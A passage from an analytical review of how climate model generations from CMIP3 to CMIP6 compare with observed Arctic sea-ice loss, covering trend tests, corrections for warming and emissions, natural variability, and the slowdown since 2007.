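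To judge single runs, they asked whether the gap between a modelled and an observed trend was larger than the uncertainty in both:

d = (modelled trend − observed trend) ÷ √(modelled error² + observed error²)

A hypothetical run that loses 0.50 million square kilometres of ice a decade differs from the observed trend by 0.34 million. If both trends have a standard error of 0.10 million, their combined error is 0.14 million, and d, the gap divided by that error, is about 2.4. The run fails because a d above roughly 1.7 counts as a mismatch at the 90% confidence level. By this test, 64% of the CMIP5 runs and 85% of the CMIP3 runs disagreed with the satellite record. Over the longer period from 1953, the shares were 50% and 79%.

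The new models were better, but most still lost ice too slowly. Six of the 56 runs lost ice faster than the real Arctic. Nine had no statistically significant decline between 1979 and 2011, under the same greenhouse gases. One run of a Canadian model was nearly ice-free by 2016, with 0.54 million square kilometres left, about a sixth of the real record low. That model had too little summer ice from the start, so the researchers had left it out of their average.

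Some of the improvement may not have come from better physics. Several CMIP5 models began the twentieth century with fairly thin winter ice, which makes summer ice easier to lose. Stroeve and colleagues suggest that modellers may also have put more effort into tuning the ice. The rapid decline was already well known by the time CMIP5 was under way, so a closer match to it is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been. The range of projections for the rest of the century was about as wide as before.

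*Assessment of Sea Ice Extent in CMIP6* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers 307 runs from 44 models in CMIP6, the collection behind the IPCC's 2021 report. Between 1979 and 2014 the average model lost 0.70 million square kilometres of September ice a decade, against 0.82 million observed. The models agreed with one another more closely than those in the previous collection, CMIP5. The standard deviation of their September trends over 1979 to 2005 was 0.26 million square kilometres a decade, down from 0.34 million. But their average September extent for the same period was less accurate, at 7.54 million square kilometres, compared with about 6.75 million observed and 6.85 million in CMIP5. In March the average CMIP6 model lost ice slightly too fast, whereas the CMIP5 average had lost it too slowly.

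*Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6* (Notz, Dörr and colleagues, 2020) uses ice area instead of extent and measures loss against cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Between 1979 and 2014, the Arctic lost about 2.7 square metres of September ice for each tonne of carbon dioxide people emitted. Allowing for chance and measurement error, the paper counted anything between about 1.4 and 4.1 as consistent with the observations, and 28 of 40 CMIP6 models fell in that range.

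The more telling change is that more models now overestimate the loss. Only three of 40 CMIP5 models lost more ice per tonne of CO2 than the real Arctic, compared with ten of 40 in CMIP6. We would expect errors in both directions from models that are uncertain but have no shared bias. CMIP6 models still lose ice too slowly on average, but the gap is much smaller than in 2007.

Notz and colleagues could not tell whether the physics had improved, because the estimates of past forcing used in the models also changed between the two collections. Ozone forcing, for instance, was about 80% higher in CMIP6, and more forcing would melt more ice even in an unchanged model. Many of the models that simulate a realistic loss of ice also overestimate global warming.

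The spread in how much Arctic sea ice models simulate has hardly narrowed over three generations of models. CMIP6 models put average September ice area in 1979 to 1998 anywhere from about 3 million to about 10 million square kilometres, while the real figure was about 6 million. Their September ice volumes range from under 5,000 to more than 30,000 cubic kilometres, and chance accounts for only about 2,000 cubic kilometres of that spread. When models disagree this much, an accurate average is little evidence that any one of them is accurate.

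### How the end year changes the verdict

The published comparisons end in different years, and the end year strongly affects the result. Trends in the table are September losses in millions of square kilometres per decade, except in the 2007 paper, which used percentages. The last column is the model average divided by the observed trend, so 100% is a perfect match and a lower figure means the models underestimated the rate of loss.

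| Period | Models | Observed | Model average | Modelled share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2005 | CMIP5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 107% | Shu and colleagues |
| 1979–2005 | CMIP6 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 113% | Shu and colleagues |
| 1979–2006 | CMIP3 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 47% | Stroeve and colleagues, 2007 |
| 1979–2011 | CMIP3 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 42% | Stroeve and colleagues, 2012 |
| 1979–2011 | CMIP5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 60% | Stroeve and colleagues, 2012 |
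| 1979–2014 | CMIP6 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 85% | Shu and colleagues |
| 2000–2014 | CMIP6 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 57% | Shu and colleagues |

The CMIP5 models simulated sea-ice loss at about the observed rate, or slightly faster, when compared with observations up to 2005, but far too slowly when compared with observations up to 2011. The results differ partly because the two comparisons used different selections of CMIP5 models, but mostly because the observed long-term rate of loss rose from 0.54 to 0.84 million square kilometres a decade when six more years were added to the record.

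The models matched observations worst from 2000 to 2014, when 83% of CMIP6 runs lost ice too slowly. Ice loss in those years was heaviest in the Laptev and Kara seas, north of Siberia, a pattern the model average does not show. An average of many runs could hardly show a short burst of rapid loss in any case.

The plateau after 2007 has the opposite effect. The published trends allow a rough rescoring of the 2007 models. NSIDC's *Sea Ice Today* puts the decline in the annual minimum from 1979 to 2025 at about 0.74 million square kilometres per decade, or 12.1% of the 1981 to 2010 average per decade. These are daily minimums, while the models' figures are September averages, but the two are close. For 2025, NOAA gives a minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres and a September average of 4.75 million. According to NSIDC, the 2026 minimum was also 4.60 million, so adding that year barely changes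 the trend.

In the CMIP3 average, sea ice shrank by 0.35 million square kilometres a decade up to 2011. On the common baseline of 1981 to 2010, that is about 5.7% a decade, against the observed 12.1%. At that pace until now, the models would have produced 47% of the observed trend. The modelled loss probably sped up, since it was about one and a half times as fast in 1995 to 2006 as in 1979 to 2006. Applying the faster pace to the whole period, which favours the models, gives about 0.55 million square kilometres a decade, or 74% of the observed trend. The true figure is likely to be between the two. The 2007 models therefore underestimated the loss over the whole satellite record, but the error is smaller than it looked in 2011.

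A stricter check would use only the years after the models were published. The September minimum has had no significant trend since 2007, while the models on average projected a loss of 0.7 to 1.1 million square kilometres over two decades. Counting from 2007, the models projected too much loss. But the ice shrank suddenly that year, and every earlier minimum was above 5.3 million square kilometres. Counting from 2006, the ice has lost at least 0.7 million square kilometres, which is within the projected range. Neither result deserves much trust, because moving the start by one year changes the conclusion.

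The winter trend is also sensitive to which years are included. Chan et al. (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea ice decline*, calculated trends over moving 20-year windows. The decline had stopped being statistically significant in the most recent windows, but it became significant again when they added the record-low winters of 2025 and 2026.

The longest record is the fairest test because it gives any single year the least weight. Over that record, model averages from all three generations show September ice declining more slowly than the satellite record does, though the gap has narrowed with each generation. It narrowed partly because the models changed and partly because comparisons for newer generations end in later years.

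### Whether finer grids would show faster loss

Some researchers think the models still simulate ice loss too slowly, and that large grid cells are a main cause. Most climate models divide the ocean into cells tens to hundreds of kilometres wide. Gou, Lohmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cracking the Code of Arctic Sea Ice* that models with cells this large miss several processes that melt ice, so current projections may underestimate future loss.

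Their main example is the ocean eddy, a swirl of water that in the Arctic is typically a few kilometres across. Eddies carry warm water under the ice edge, where it melts the sides of floes. Small floes melt faster because they have more edge for their area. Meltwater at the ice edge helps create new eddies, while the ice damps them, so less ice should mean more eddies and more melting. A model with coarse cells has to approximate these processes with a formula.

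Finer models also simulate stronger atmospheric rivers and storms. Atmospheric rivers, which are narrow bands of very moist air, trap heat over the ice, and strong storms raise long waves that break up large floes. Coarse models underestimate the heat that flows in from the Pacific through the Bering Strait, which is narrow compared with their cells.

Each of these mechanisms is plausible, and most would speed up melting, but there is little evidence that together they explain why the models lose ice too slowly. *Cracking the Code of Arctic Sea Ice* is a perspective article that makes a case without running a new test of it. Its evidence that models underestimate recent loss comes from the 2007 Stroeve paper and from Shu and colleagues, whose observations end in 2006 and 2014 respectively, before most of the plateau. The article also points out that finer models tend to have less ice, but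 a model can have less ice without losing it any faster.

According to Frankignoul et al. (2024), Long and colleagues (2021) compared 35 CMIP6 models with observations and found that the quality of the simulated late-summer ice did not depend on grid-cell size. This does not fully answer Gou and colleagues either, because the comparison covers the ice's average state but not its trend, and almost all CMIP6 models are too coarse to simulate Arctic eddies. If the benefit of higher resolution appears only when cells shrink to a kilometre or two, a comparison among coarse models would not show it.

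Finer cells would also bring problems, because nearly all climate models treat sea ice as a continuous sheet, an assumption that breaks down once a cell is no bigger than a single floe. Gou and colleagues accept that higher resolution alone does not guarantee more realistic floes, and want new methods that simulate individual floes. A convincing test would be to run the same model at coarse and fine resolution over the satellite era, many times each to allow for chance, and compare the trends.

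## Correcting for the emissions and warming that actually occurred

A model can lose sea ice at the observed rate and still have its physics wrong. Its ice loss depends on how fast its climate warms and on how much ice it loses for each degree of warming:

ice loss per decade = ice loss per degree × degrees of warming per decade

Suppose the Arctic loses 0.80 million square kilometres of September ice a decade while the world warms by 0.20 °C a decade, a loss of 4 million square kilometres per degree. A hypothetical model that warms by 0.30 °C a decade and loses only 2.67 million per degree would also lose 0.80 million a decade, so its ice trend would look correct. Its two errors cancel, much as errors did in Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection, but the model would predict far too much ice at 2 °C of warming.

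To expose such errors, researchers divide the ice loss by the warming or by human carbon dioxide emissions over the same years. This is similar to correcting global temperature forecasts for forcing. It works because ice cover and global temperature are closely related in climate models. *Sea ice trends in climate models* (Rosenblum and Eisenman, 2016) reports a correlation of −0.94 between the two in the CMIP5 average from 1900 to 2100, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

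### Ice loss per degree of warming

Winton (2011) compared climate models with the satellite record and found that the real Arctic had lost more ice per degree of warming than any of the models. To estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance, Winton used a long run of one American model with constant forcing, in which ice and temperature varied only naturally. The models fell short of the observed figure by between one and more than two standard deviations of that variation. Chance often produces a gap of one standard deviation but rarely one of two, so the evidence was strong against the least sensitive models and weak against those closest to the observations.

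Rosenblum and Eisenman tested the newer CMIP5 models, whose ice trends had looked much better. They compared 118 runs from 40 models with observations from 1979 to 2013, using annual-average extent instead of September extent. Thirteen runs (11%) lost ice at least as fast as the real Arctic, which suggested that chance could explain the difference between the observations and the average model. But every run with an ice trend close to the observed one had warmed 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as observed. The runs that warmed at about the right rate all lost at least 30% less ice than observed.

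They then estimated how much ice each run would have lost if it had warmed at the observed rate:

corrected ice trend = (modelled ice trend ÷ modelled warming trend) × observed warming trend

For the imaginary model, this gives 0.80 ÷ 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.53 million square kilometres a decade. The model seemed to match the observed loss perfectly, but its corrected rate is a third too slow. After the correction, none of the 118 runs lost ice as fast as the real Arctic. A bell curve fitted to the runs put the chance of a loss that fast at 0.02%, down from 12% before the correction.

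The formula assumes that a model loses the same amount of ice per degree however fast it warms, which is only roughly true. Rosenblum and Eisenman therefore tried a method that needs no rescaling. They took every overlapping 35-year period in the model runs from 1900 to 2100, 13,354 in all, and kept the 1,232 in which the world warmed about as fast as it did between 1979 and 2013. Only one of those periods lost as much ice as was observed. This method assumes that the link between ice and temperature stays the same for two centuries, but its results closely match the formula's.

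Errors in the observations could account for part of the gap. Thermometers are sparse near the poles and in parts of Africa, so the temperature record may understate global warming, which would make the ice look more sensitive to warming than it is. But even the best of the fast-melting runs would be consistent with observations only if the true warming were about 1.4 times the recorded warming.

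A more serious weakness is that the comparison stops in 2013, the year after the record low, and Winton's stops even earlier. Since 2013, global temperature has reached new records while September ice has hardly declined, so the observed ice loss per degree of warming is now lower. Repeating the comparison with data up to 2024 would probably show a smaller gap between the models and observations.

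### Ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide

Notz and Stroeve's *Observed Arctic sea-ice loss directly follows anthropogenic CO2 emission* (2016) relates ice loss to emissions instead of warming. They plotted 30-year averages of September sea-ice area, which suppress natural variability, against the total carbon dioxide people had emitted. The relationship was almost linear in both the observations from 1953 to 2015 and the CMIP5 models. The Arctic had lost 3.0 ± 0.3 square metres of September ice for each tonne of carbon dioxide. NSIDC compared a tonne to the emissions from a 4,000-kilometre car journey.

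Their explanation starts from the heat budget at the ice edge, the southern limit of the ice. Over a year, the surface there must gain as much heat from sunlight and the air as it gives off. Extra carbon dioxide increases the infrared radiation that reaches the ice from the air, while the heat given off stays about the same because the surface at the ice edge is similar wherever the edge lies. So the budget balances again only when the edge has retreated north to a latitude where weaker sunlight offsets the extra infrared. The line is straight because the area inside a circle of latitude shrinks towards the pole nearly in proportion to the yearly sunlight at that latitude, so each extra unit of infrared removes about the same area of ice.

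Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted must also add about the same amount of infrared radiation. Each additional tonne in the air has slightly less effect than the one before it, but as emissions continue, the oceans absorb a smaller share of each tonne, so more stays in the air. These two effects roughly cancel.

This account gives heat carried by ocean currents only a minor role. Notz and Stroeve accepted that ocean heat might have changed steadily over the same decades, which would also fit a straight line, but they knew of no evidence that it had. Gou and colleagues attribute much more of the ice melt to the ocean. The straight-line relationship also fails in the Antarctic, where winds and ocean heat largely control the ice.

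Most models lose less sea ice per tonne of CO2 than the Arctic did. The CMIP5 average was 1.75 square metres, give or take 0.67, over the period in which each model's ice declined to nearly nothing. Using only the steepest 61-year stretch of each run, the same length as the observed record, raised the average only to 1.95. Even these figures may overstate the models' sensitivity to CO2, because the models may have simulated too little aerosol cooling in recent decades, which would have melted extra ice.

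### Why the models lose too little ice

Notz and Stroeve attributed the shortfall to infrared radiation reaching the surface. They inferred that most models underestimate the increase in this radiation, because the models with the smallest increase per tonne of carbon dioxide also lost the least ice. They could not check this directly because surface measurements are too uncertain. They also found that models that warm more for a given rise in carbon dioxide lose more ice, and took this as a sign that the real climate warms at the upper end of the models' range.

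Rosenblum and Eisenman's findings count against the inference that the models simply warmed too little, because models with the right warming still have the wrong ice loss. The error more likely lies in how much the Arctic warms per degree of global warming, or in how the ice responds to Arctic warming. Notz and Stroeve allowed for the first possibility by warning that a model with the wrong ratio of Arctic to global warming would give misleading estimates of global warming from sea ice.

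Rosenblum and Eisenman also objected to treating emissions as the direct cause of ice loss. They examined 30 runs of a single model that had identical emissions and differed only in their starting conditions. The runs that happened to warm more also lost more ice, so the ice responds to temperature in a way that a rule based on emissions alone cannot represent. The objection matters less when the rule is used as a long-run summary, because emissions drive most of the warming over many decades. Over 20 or 30 years, however, natural variability can change both the warming and the ice loss without any change in emissions.

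### The CMIP6 models on both measures

The two measures are related:

ice loss per tonne = ice loss per degree × warming per tonne

A model can therefore pass the per-tonne test by warming too much, as the imaginary model would, because it lost the right amount of ice for its emissions. Notz and colleagues estimated the observed loss from 1979 to 2014 at 4.01 million square kilometres per degree of warming and counted anything within 1.28 million of that as plausible. The imaginary model lost 2.67 million per degree, which is just below that range.

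Many real models behave the same way. Of the 40 CMIP6 models, 28 simulated a plausible ice loss per tonne of emissions, but only 11 simulated a plausible loss per degree of warming. Nine of the 40 CMIP5 models and none of the CMIP3 models met the per-degree test. The CMIP6 average was closer to the observations than the CMIP5 or CMIP3 average, but still outside the plausible range. All three generations underestimated ice loss per degree up to 2014, including many models whose ice trends looked right.

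Thirteen CMIP6 models simulated both a plausible ice loss and a plausible rise in global temperature. Three of them are versions of one German model and two are versions of one American model, so the thirteen are not all independent. Among the other models, those with a reasonable ice loss tended to warm too much, and those with reasonable warming lost too little ice. The models that lost ice fastest per tonne emitted also warmed the most per tonne, possibly because their clouds amplify warming more strongly.

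The comparison uses only one run of each model, so chance may have moved a few models across the line in either direction.

### Testing the rule on 2005 to 2024

Notz and Stroeve saw little reason to expect the loss per tonne to change substantially in the foreseeable future. The two decades from 2005 to 2024 provide a rough test, although half of them had passed when the paper appeared. The paper put emissions at 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the middle of that period, which makes 700 billion tonnes over 20 years. The rule then predicts:

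700 billion tonnes × 3 square metres = 2,100 billion square metres = 2.1 million square kilometres

The rule predicted at least three times the observed loss. England, Polvani and colleagues report in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (2025) that September extent fell by 0.35 million square kilometres a decade in the NSIDC record and 0.29 million in a European one. Over two decades, these trends amount to a loss of 0.6 to 0.7 million square kilometres. Neither trend differs significantly from zero.

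The inputs are rough, but better ones would not close the gap between predicted and observed ice loss. Emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year would raise the predicted loss to 2.4 million square kilometres. The rule also applies to ice area, while these trends are in extent, but England and colleagues repeated their analysis with area and their main results did not change.

The observed loss per tonne depends heavily on the length of the record. Stroeve's figure for 1979 to 2024 comes from a 2025 Guardian article that e-mc2.gr reposted as *Dramatic slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice surprises scientists*. The last row shows the extent trends divided by 700 billion tonnes.

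| Observations used | Ice lost per tonne (square metres) | Loss for 700 billion tonnes (million square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–2015 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1979–2014 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1979–2024 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2005–2024 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Adding ten years of nearly level ice to the satellite record lowered the estimated long-run ice loss only from 2.7 to 2.5 square metres per tonne of CO2 emitted. The new estimate is below the range of 2.7 to 3.3 that Notz and Stroeve gave in 2016, though their record began in 1953 and the newer one begins in 1979. Their margin of ±0.3 was probably too narrow.

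A 20-year test done in 2012 would have shown that the rule underestimated ice loss, while one done in 2024 would have shown that it greatly overestimated it. From 1993 to 2012, extent fell by about 2.8 million square kilometres, four to five times as fast as from 2005 to 2024. Even if people had emitted 35 billion tonnes every year from 1993 to 2012, more than they did for most of that period, the loss would come to 4 square metres per tonne.

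The rule linking emissions to September sea ice is a poor guide to the next 20 years, because natural variability can hide the effect of emissions for that long. For the same reason, its failure over one 20-year period does not show that the long-run link has weakened. The link would be in doubt if ice stayed level for much longer, but the rule relies on 30-year averages, which smooth out variability and would be slow to reflect the change. These averages keep falling for years after the ice has levelled off, as the icier Septembers of the 1980s and 1990s drop out of them.

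Dividing by warming instead of emissions would not rescue the forecast either, since the world warmed quickly while the ice barely shrank.

Using data up to 2024, England and colleagues found the slowdown in every month of the year. Chan et al. found that the record-low winters that followed made the winter decline significant again. CANARI (2026), a British research programme that supported the Chan et al. study, describes the 2025 drop as the largest from one winter to the next in the satellite record. The study tested winter trends, so it does not show whether the September decline has resumed.

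England and colleagues looked for model runs that reproduced the slowdown, losing as little September ice as the Arctic did from 2005 to 2024. Nearly every model had some. The two exceptions were the British UKESM1-0-LL and the Canadian CanESM5-1. Both have a high climate sensitivity, meaning they warm a lot for a given rise in carbon dioxide, and their ice declined too strongly for natural variability to offset.

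## Allowing for natural swings in sea ice

The Arctic has lost little September ice since 2005. Whether that counts against the climate models depends on how far chance alone can slow the loss. Any observed trend is the sum of two parts:

observed trend = forced trend + effect of natural variability

Satellites record only the sum, but the spread of an ensemble's runs around their average shows how likely a slow spell is.

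Suppose a model's runs lose an average of 0.70 million square kilometres of September ice a decade over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 0.45 million between runs. For a run to lose less than 0.29 million a decade, natural swings have to offset at least 0.41 million of the forced loss, or 0.9 standard deviations. If the runs follow a bell curve, about 18% would lose that little. If the forced loss were 1.20 million a decade instead, only about 2% would, and an ensemble of 16 runs would usually contain none.

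A flat spell also becomes less likely as the period gets longer, because the forced loss keeps adding up while the natural swings partly cancel out. A flat spell of seven years is weak evidence against a model, but one of 40 years would be strong evidence.

### Pauses that researchers expected

Kay, Holland and Jahn (2011), in *Inter-annual to multi-decadal Arctic sea ice extent trends in a warming world*, studied six runs of the climate model CCSM4 with the same forcing. Two of the six showed no statistically significant decline in September ice between 1979 and 2005, although the real ice clearly shrank over that period. The model could also produce ice growth lasting several decades at any time until about the middle of this century. However, natural variability alone could not reproduce the fastest observed losses over any period from two years to more than fifty.

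Four years later, Swart, Fyfe and colleagues (2015) estimated how likely such pauses were. September ice had shown a slight upward trend from 2007 to 2013, and some news reports speculated about a recovery. The team counted how often similar seven-year trends occurred in the CMIP5 runs and in 30 runs of a single model. According to Jahn, a co-author, a flat or rising seven-year trend had a 34% chance of occurring. The very fast loss leading up to 2007 had only a 5% chance, as did a period of little change lasting 20 years or more.

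The 30 runs of the single model were spread almost as widely as the runs of all the CMIP5 models together. Ed Hawkins, another co-author, concluded in Climate Lab Book's *Arctic sea-ice decline erratic as expected* that much of the disagreement between models over short trends comes from chance, not from differences in their physics. Hawkins compares the ice to a ball bouncing down a bumpy hill, which can move sideways or even upwards for a while on its way to the bottom.

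Rong Zhang, an oceanographer at a US government laboratory, used a simulation of 3,600 years of Arctic climate to look for the causes of natural swings in sea ice. Zhang found three: heat carried north by the Atlantic, heat carried north by the Pacific, and winds that push ice out of the central Arctic. In 2015 all three were adding to the ice loss, and Zhang warned that the loss would slow if they reversed. Zhang also said that extending the trend in the short observed record would overestimate future loss (McSweeney, 2015, *Natural variability could slow the pace of Arctic summer sea ice loss*).

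England and colleagues call the Kay and Swart studies "remarkably prescient", which is a little generous. Both studies showed that a long pause was possible before anyone could see the present one, and many people denied or ignored that possibility after the record low of 2012. But neither study predicted that a long pause would happen. The annual minimum has now gone 20 years, from 2007 to 2026, without a significant trend, which is close to an outcome that Swart's study gave a 5% chance. Either something unlikely happened or the estimated probability was too low.

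### The slowdown since 2005

England and colleagues returned to the question with ten more years of data and far more model runs. They used two satellite records for 1979 to 2024, one from NSIDC and one European. They worked mainly with ice extent because the records differ on ice area in the early years.

September sea ice shrank unusually slowly from 2005 to 2024, by 0.35 million square kilometres a decade in the NSIDC record and 0.29 million in the European one. No other 20-year period since 1979 had so slow a loss in the European record, and only one did in the NSIDC record.

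For comparison, the team used all 14 models with at least ten runs, five from the older CMIP5 collection and nine from the newer CMIP6. The largest had 100 runs. A run counted as a pause if its September sea-ice trend for 2005 to 2024 was a loss of less than 0.29 million square kilometres a decade, the stricter of the two observed figures. As a check, they also counted every run whose decline was not statistically significant, which gave a slightly higher share of pauses. They gave models with more runs more weight in the averages.

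Nearly 20% of runs lost less ice than the real Arctic did, though the share ranged from zero to about 40% depending on the model. The overall share hardly changed when the team kept only models with realistic ice loss, with a plausible climate sensitivity or with about the right amount of ice at the start.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to modelling study*, Andrew Shepherd, who directs a British polar research centre, said that most people would see a 20% chance as slim, and that even this figure could mislead because two extreme melt years distort the recent trend. Without them, Shepherd argued, the decline would almost certainly be significant. (Shepherd named 2008 and 2011, but the record lows came in 2007 and 2012.) The arithmetic is right, since both lows fall in the first half of the period and so flatten the trend line. However, leaving out the two lowest years is also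 a selective choice, and the same years made the earlier decline look steeper.

A more serious uncertainty, which also affected Notz's test of sea-ice trends, is whether the models exaggerate natural swings. If they do, the chance of a pause is below 20%.

Shepherd's second criticism was that extent ignores thickness, and that the ice has kept thinning. England and colleagues did check volume, with PIOMAS, a computer reconstruction of Arctic ice that uses observations. The loss slowed to about 400 cubic kilometres a decade from 2010 to 2024, against about 2,900 a decade for the whole period since 1979, and the recent trend is not significant. The paper gives these figures as 0.4 million and 2.9 million, but both should be in thousands. It puts the total loss since 1979 at more than 10,000 cubic kilometres, which fits 2,900 a decade over four and a half decades, or about 13,000. The PIOMAS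 graph in its supplement is also in thousands.

Shepherd's own data show October ice thinning by 0.6 centimetres a year since 2010. That is 6 centimetres a decade, or 360 cubic kilometres if the ice covers 6 million square kilometres. This is close to the PIOMAS figure, though the two cover different months. Both sources therefore show ice still thinning, but far more slowly than before.

### How long the pause could last

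To estimate how long the slowdown might continue, England and colleagues followed the runs that had paused. Nearly half were still paused five years later, and about a quarter after ten. The researchers counted a pause as continuing if the trend over the whole period since 2005 was a loss of less than 0.29 million square kilometres a decade. The ice could therefore shrink somewhat in the extra years without ending the pause.

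These odds are rough, differing by about 25 percentage points from model to model. The team also had to leave out models with fewer than five paused runs, which favours models in which pauses happen easily. About 25% of runs in the remaining models had paused, so if the real pause is rarer than that, its expected length is probably an overestimate.

In the model runs, a pause tended to be followed by faster ice loss. In 2025 the paused runs had on average 0.6 million square kilometres more September ice than the others, but most of this difference disappeared within a decade. Over 2024 to 2028 their decline was steeper than the long-term one by about 0.6 million square kilometres a decade. England (2025), in *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, warns that loss could return "with renewed intensity". It had not done so by September 2026, when the minimum equalled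 that of 2025.

### How much of the slowdown is chance

Outside influences such as air pollution can also slow ice loss. Arctic sea ice expanded from the 1940s to the 1970s while greenhouse gas emissions rose, partly because of aerosol pollution from Europe and North America. Those regions now emit far less aerosol pollution, so this effect is much weaker today.

England and colleagues looked for a forced slowdown in two ways. They first compared each model's average trend for 2005 to 2024 with the observed trend. In over 85% of the models, the forced loss was larger than the observed loss, which implies that natural variability reduced the real loss. They then asked whether the forced loss had itself slowed since the previous 20 years. About half the models showed a modest slowdown and half a modest speed-up.

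Forcing accounted for the whole slowdown in only two combinations of model and emissions scenario. One used CESM2, an American model that reacts unusually strongly to smoke from fires. On this evidence, natural variability very probably contributed to the slowdown, but the models cannot show whether forcing did too. They also cannot reveal a cause that all of them leave out.

### Winter ice

The slowdown in the 2005 to 2024 data appeared in every month, but winter and summer have since diverged. Chan et al. examined two phases of the ice year, the growth phase from November to January and the peak in February and March. Between the winters of 2024 and 2025, average extent fell by 0.72 million square kilometres in the growth phase and by 0.93 million at the peak, the largest one-year drop in the satellite record for each phase. In 2026, average extent in the growth phase set another record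 low, at 11.3 million square kilometres. Peak extent recovered by 0.30 million but was still the second lowest.

The 20-year winter trends weakened steadily in windows ending from 2016 to 2024. After the two low winters, they again showed a significant decline in both phases. The 30-year trend showed a significant decline throughout.

If two winters can make the decline significant again, two winters with more ice might reverse that, so Chan et al. also looked at what followed similar drops in CMIP6 models. The drop at the 2025 peak was outside the range that contains 95% of simulated changes at the same level of Arctic warming, but some model years matched it. In every matching case, the ice recovered a little the next year but did not return to its earlier level, as also happened in the observations in 2026. Chan et al. estimate a more than 75% chance that the 20-year decline at the winter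 peak stays significant through 2030, though this is based on only 13 simulated events.

None of this shows what the September ice will do. Neither winter followed a record-low summer, and the summer after the second winter had the same minimum as the summer before it. In *Arctic winter sea ice returns to significant decline* (University of Southampton, 2026), Chan describes the winter pause as a temporary slowdown within a longer decline. The September pause may or may not end the same way.

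Summer and winter ice trends can diverge partly because thin ice grows back quickly. Julienne Stroeve, who led the 2007 comparison that found that models underestimated the rate of ice loss, told the Science Media Centre that new ice grows to between 1.5 and 2 metres over a winter, which offsets part of the summer loss. This regrowth will continue to offset some of the loss until winters become too short or too mild for the ice to reach that thickness. The area that freezes can shrink before then, mostly at the outer edge, where the ice melts every summer.

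### A regime shift in 2007

Some researchers doubt that the ice is following a long-term decline with natural swings around it. Stern (2025), in *Regime Shift in Arctic Ocean Sea-Ice Extent*, argues that the September record has two parts. Until 2006, extent fell linearly by 0.55 million square kilometres a decade. In 2007 it dropped by 1.6 million, or 27%, and since then it has varied around an average of 4.63 million with no trend. Every September average from 2007 on has been lower than every earlier one, and no other year divides the record this way.

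Stern's physical explanation is the loss of old ice. Between 2005 and 2007 winds and currents carried much of the thick ice out of the Arctic, and it has not built up again. Most of the ocean now has ice less than a year old, so the September extent may reflect only how much of one winter's ice survives one summer. Livina and Lenton (2012), in *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover*, had already found an abrupt change in 2007, an extra loss of about 1 million square kilometres each summer and autumn. They first proposed that the ice had gained a second stable state, but withdrew this explanation after further tests did not consistently support it.

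To test whether a straight line fits the record, Stern fitted one to all 46 Septembers and measured how far each year lay from it. Stern then shuffled those gaps among the years and added them back to the line to make 10,000 artificial records. The trend over the last 18 years was as unusual as the real one in only 0.3% of them, so Stern rejected the straight line.

The 0.3% and the nearly 20% that England and colleagues found measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Shuffling the years breaks up any run of high or low ones, so the artificial records lack the slow swings, lasting a decade or more, that climate models produce. Stern found no significant correlation between neighbouring years, but that check could miss a swing lasting decades, partly because the fitted line absorbs some of it. Stern also tested a period that starts with the sharpest drop in the record,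 which makes the trend after it look flatter.

Rejecting a straight-line trend also doesn't establish that the trend broke. Campitelli (2025), in *The Arctic might not be in a new regime*, fitted separate trends before and after 2007 and found that the difference was barely significant for September and not significant for the yearly average. An S-shaped curve, in which loss starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again, fitted September about as well as a break did. Campitelli argues that such a curve makes physical sense because warming melts the more southerly ice first and leaves the ice in the coldest places. On that view, the slowdown needs no special explanation.

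The S-curve also has a weakness, which Campitelli admits. When fitted to the yearly average, it levels off at about 10.4 million square kilometres, so some process would have to hold the ice at that level while the Arctic warmed.

These accounts imply different futures for the ice. If it is in a new steady state, its recent trend is little help in predicting when the loss will resume. Stern still expects the loss to resume, either gradually or in another sudden step.

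### Winds, oceans and smoke

Several teams have proposed causes for the slowdown in ice loss. Cen Wang and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, attribute it to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in the air-pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. According to HKUST (2025), Wang's university in Hong Kong, the oscillation has moved from a negative to a positive phase, which traps cold air in the Arctic. The rate of ice loss fell from 11.3% a decade to 0.4% after 2012. The team projects that the effect will peak between 2030 and 2040, after which loss could speed up.

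The 0.4% figure is partly due to starting in 2012, because a trend that begins at a record low is bound to look flat. But the explanation can be tested when the oscillation turns, and it is wrong if the ice does not respond.

The recent study *How Pacific Warming Put the Brakes on Arctic Sea Ice Loss* attributes the slowdown to faster warming of the North Pacific, which it describes as a natural counterweight to human-caused climate change in the Arctic. England also suspects the tropical Pacific and the North Atlantic, but says nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. The slowdown up to 2024 occurred year-round, so a cause that acts only on summer winds would not fully explain it. England and colleagues suggest two possible year-round causes, the faster regrowth of thin ice and a change in the ocean heat reaching the ice edge.

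Smoke is a different kind of cause, because it would be forcing that the standard scenarios leave out. Fires in northern forests have grown much larger in recent years, but the scenarios hold fire emissions roughly steady. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth, DeRepentigny and Frierson (2025), in *Increasing boreal fires reduce future global warming and sea ice loss*, ran the CESM2 model with fire emissions that rise from 2015 to 2060. In the model, the smoke changed the clouds so that less sunlight reached the surface. Compared with the standard run, the world warmed 12% less, the Arctic warmed 38% less, and less ice melted.

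If the real climate behaves like that, part of the slowdown is forced, and the correction for forcing in old sea-ice projections needs to include fires. But the evidence comes from one model, CESM2, which is doubtful for this purpose because of how it simulates polar clouds. England and colleagues cite a similar experiment with a different model that seemed to give the opposite result. They want the test repeated with other models, according to the University of Washington (2025), where two of them work. Cleaner shipping fuel should meanwhile have sped up ice loss since 2020, because it cut the sulphur pollution that had been cooling the climate.

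### Whether variability explains too much

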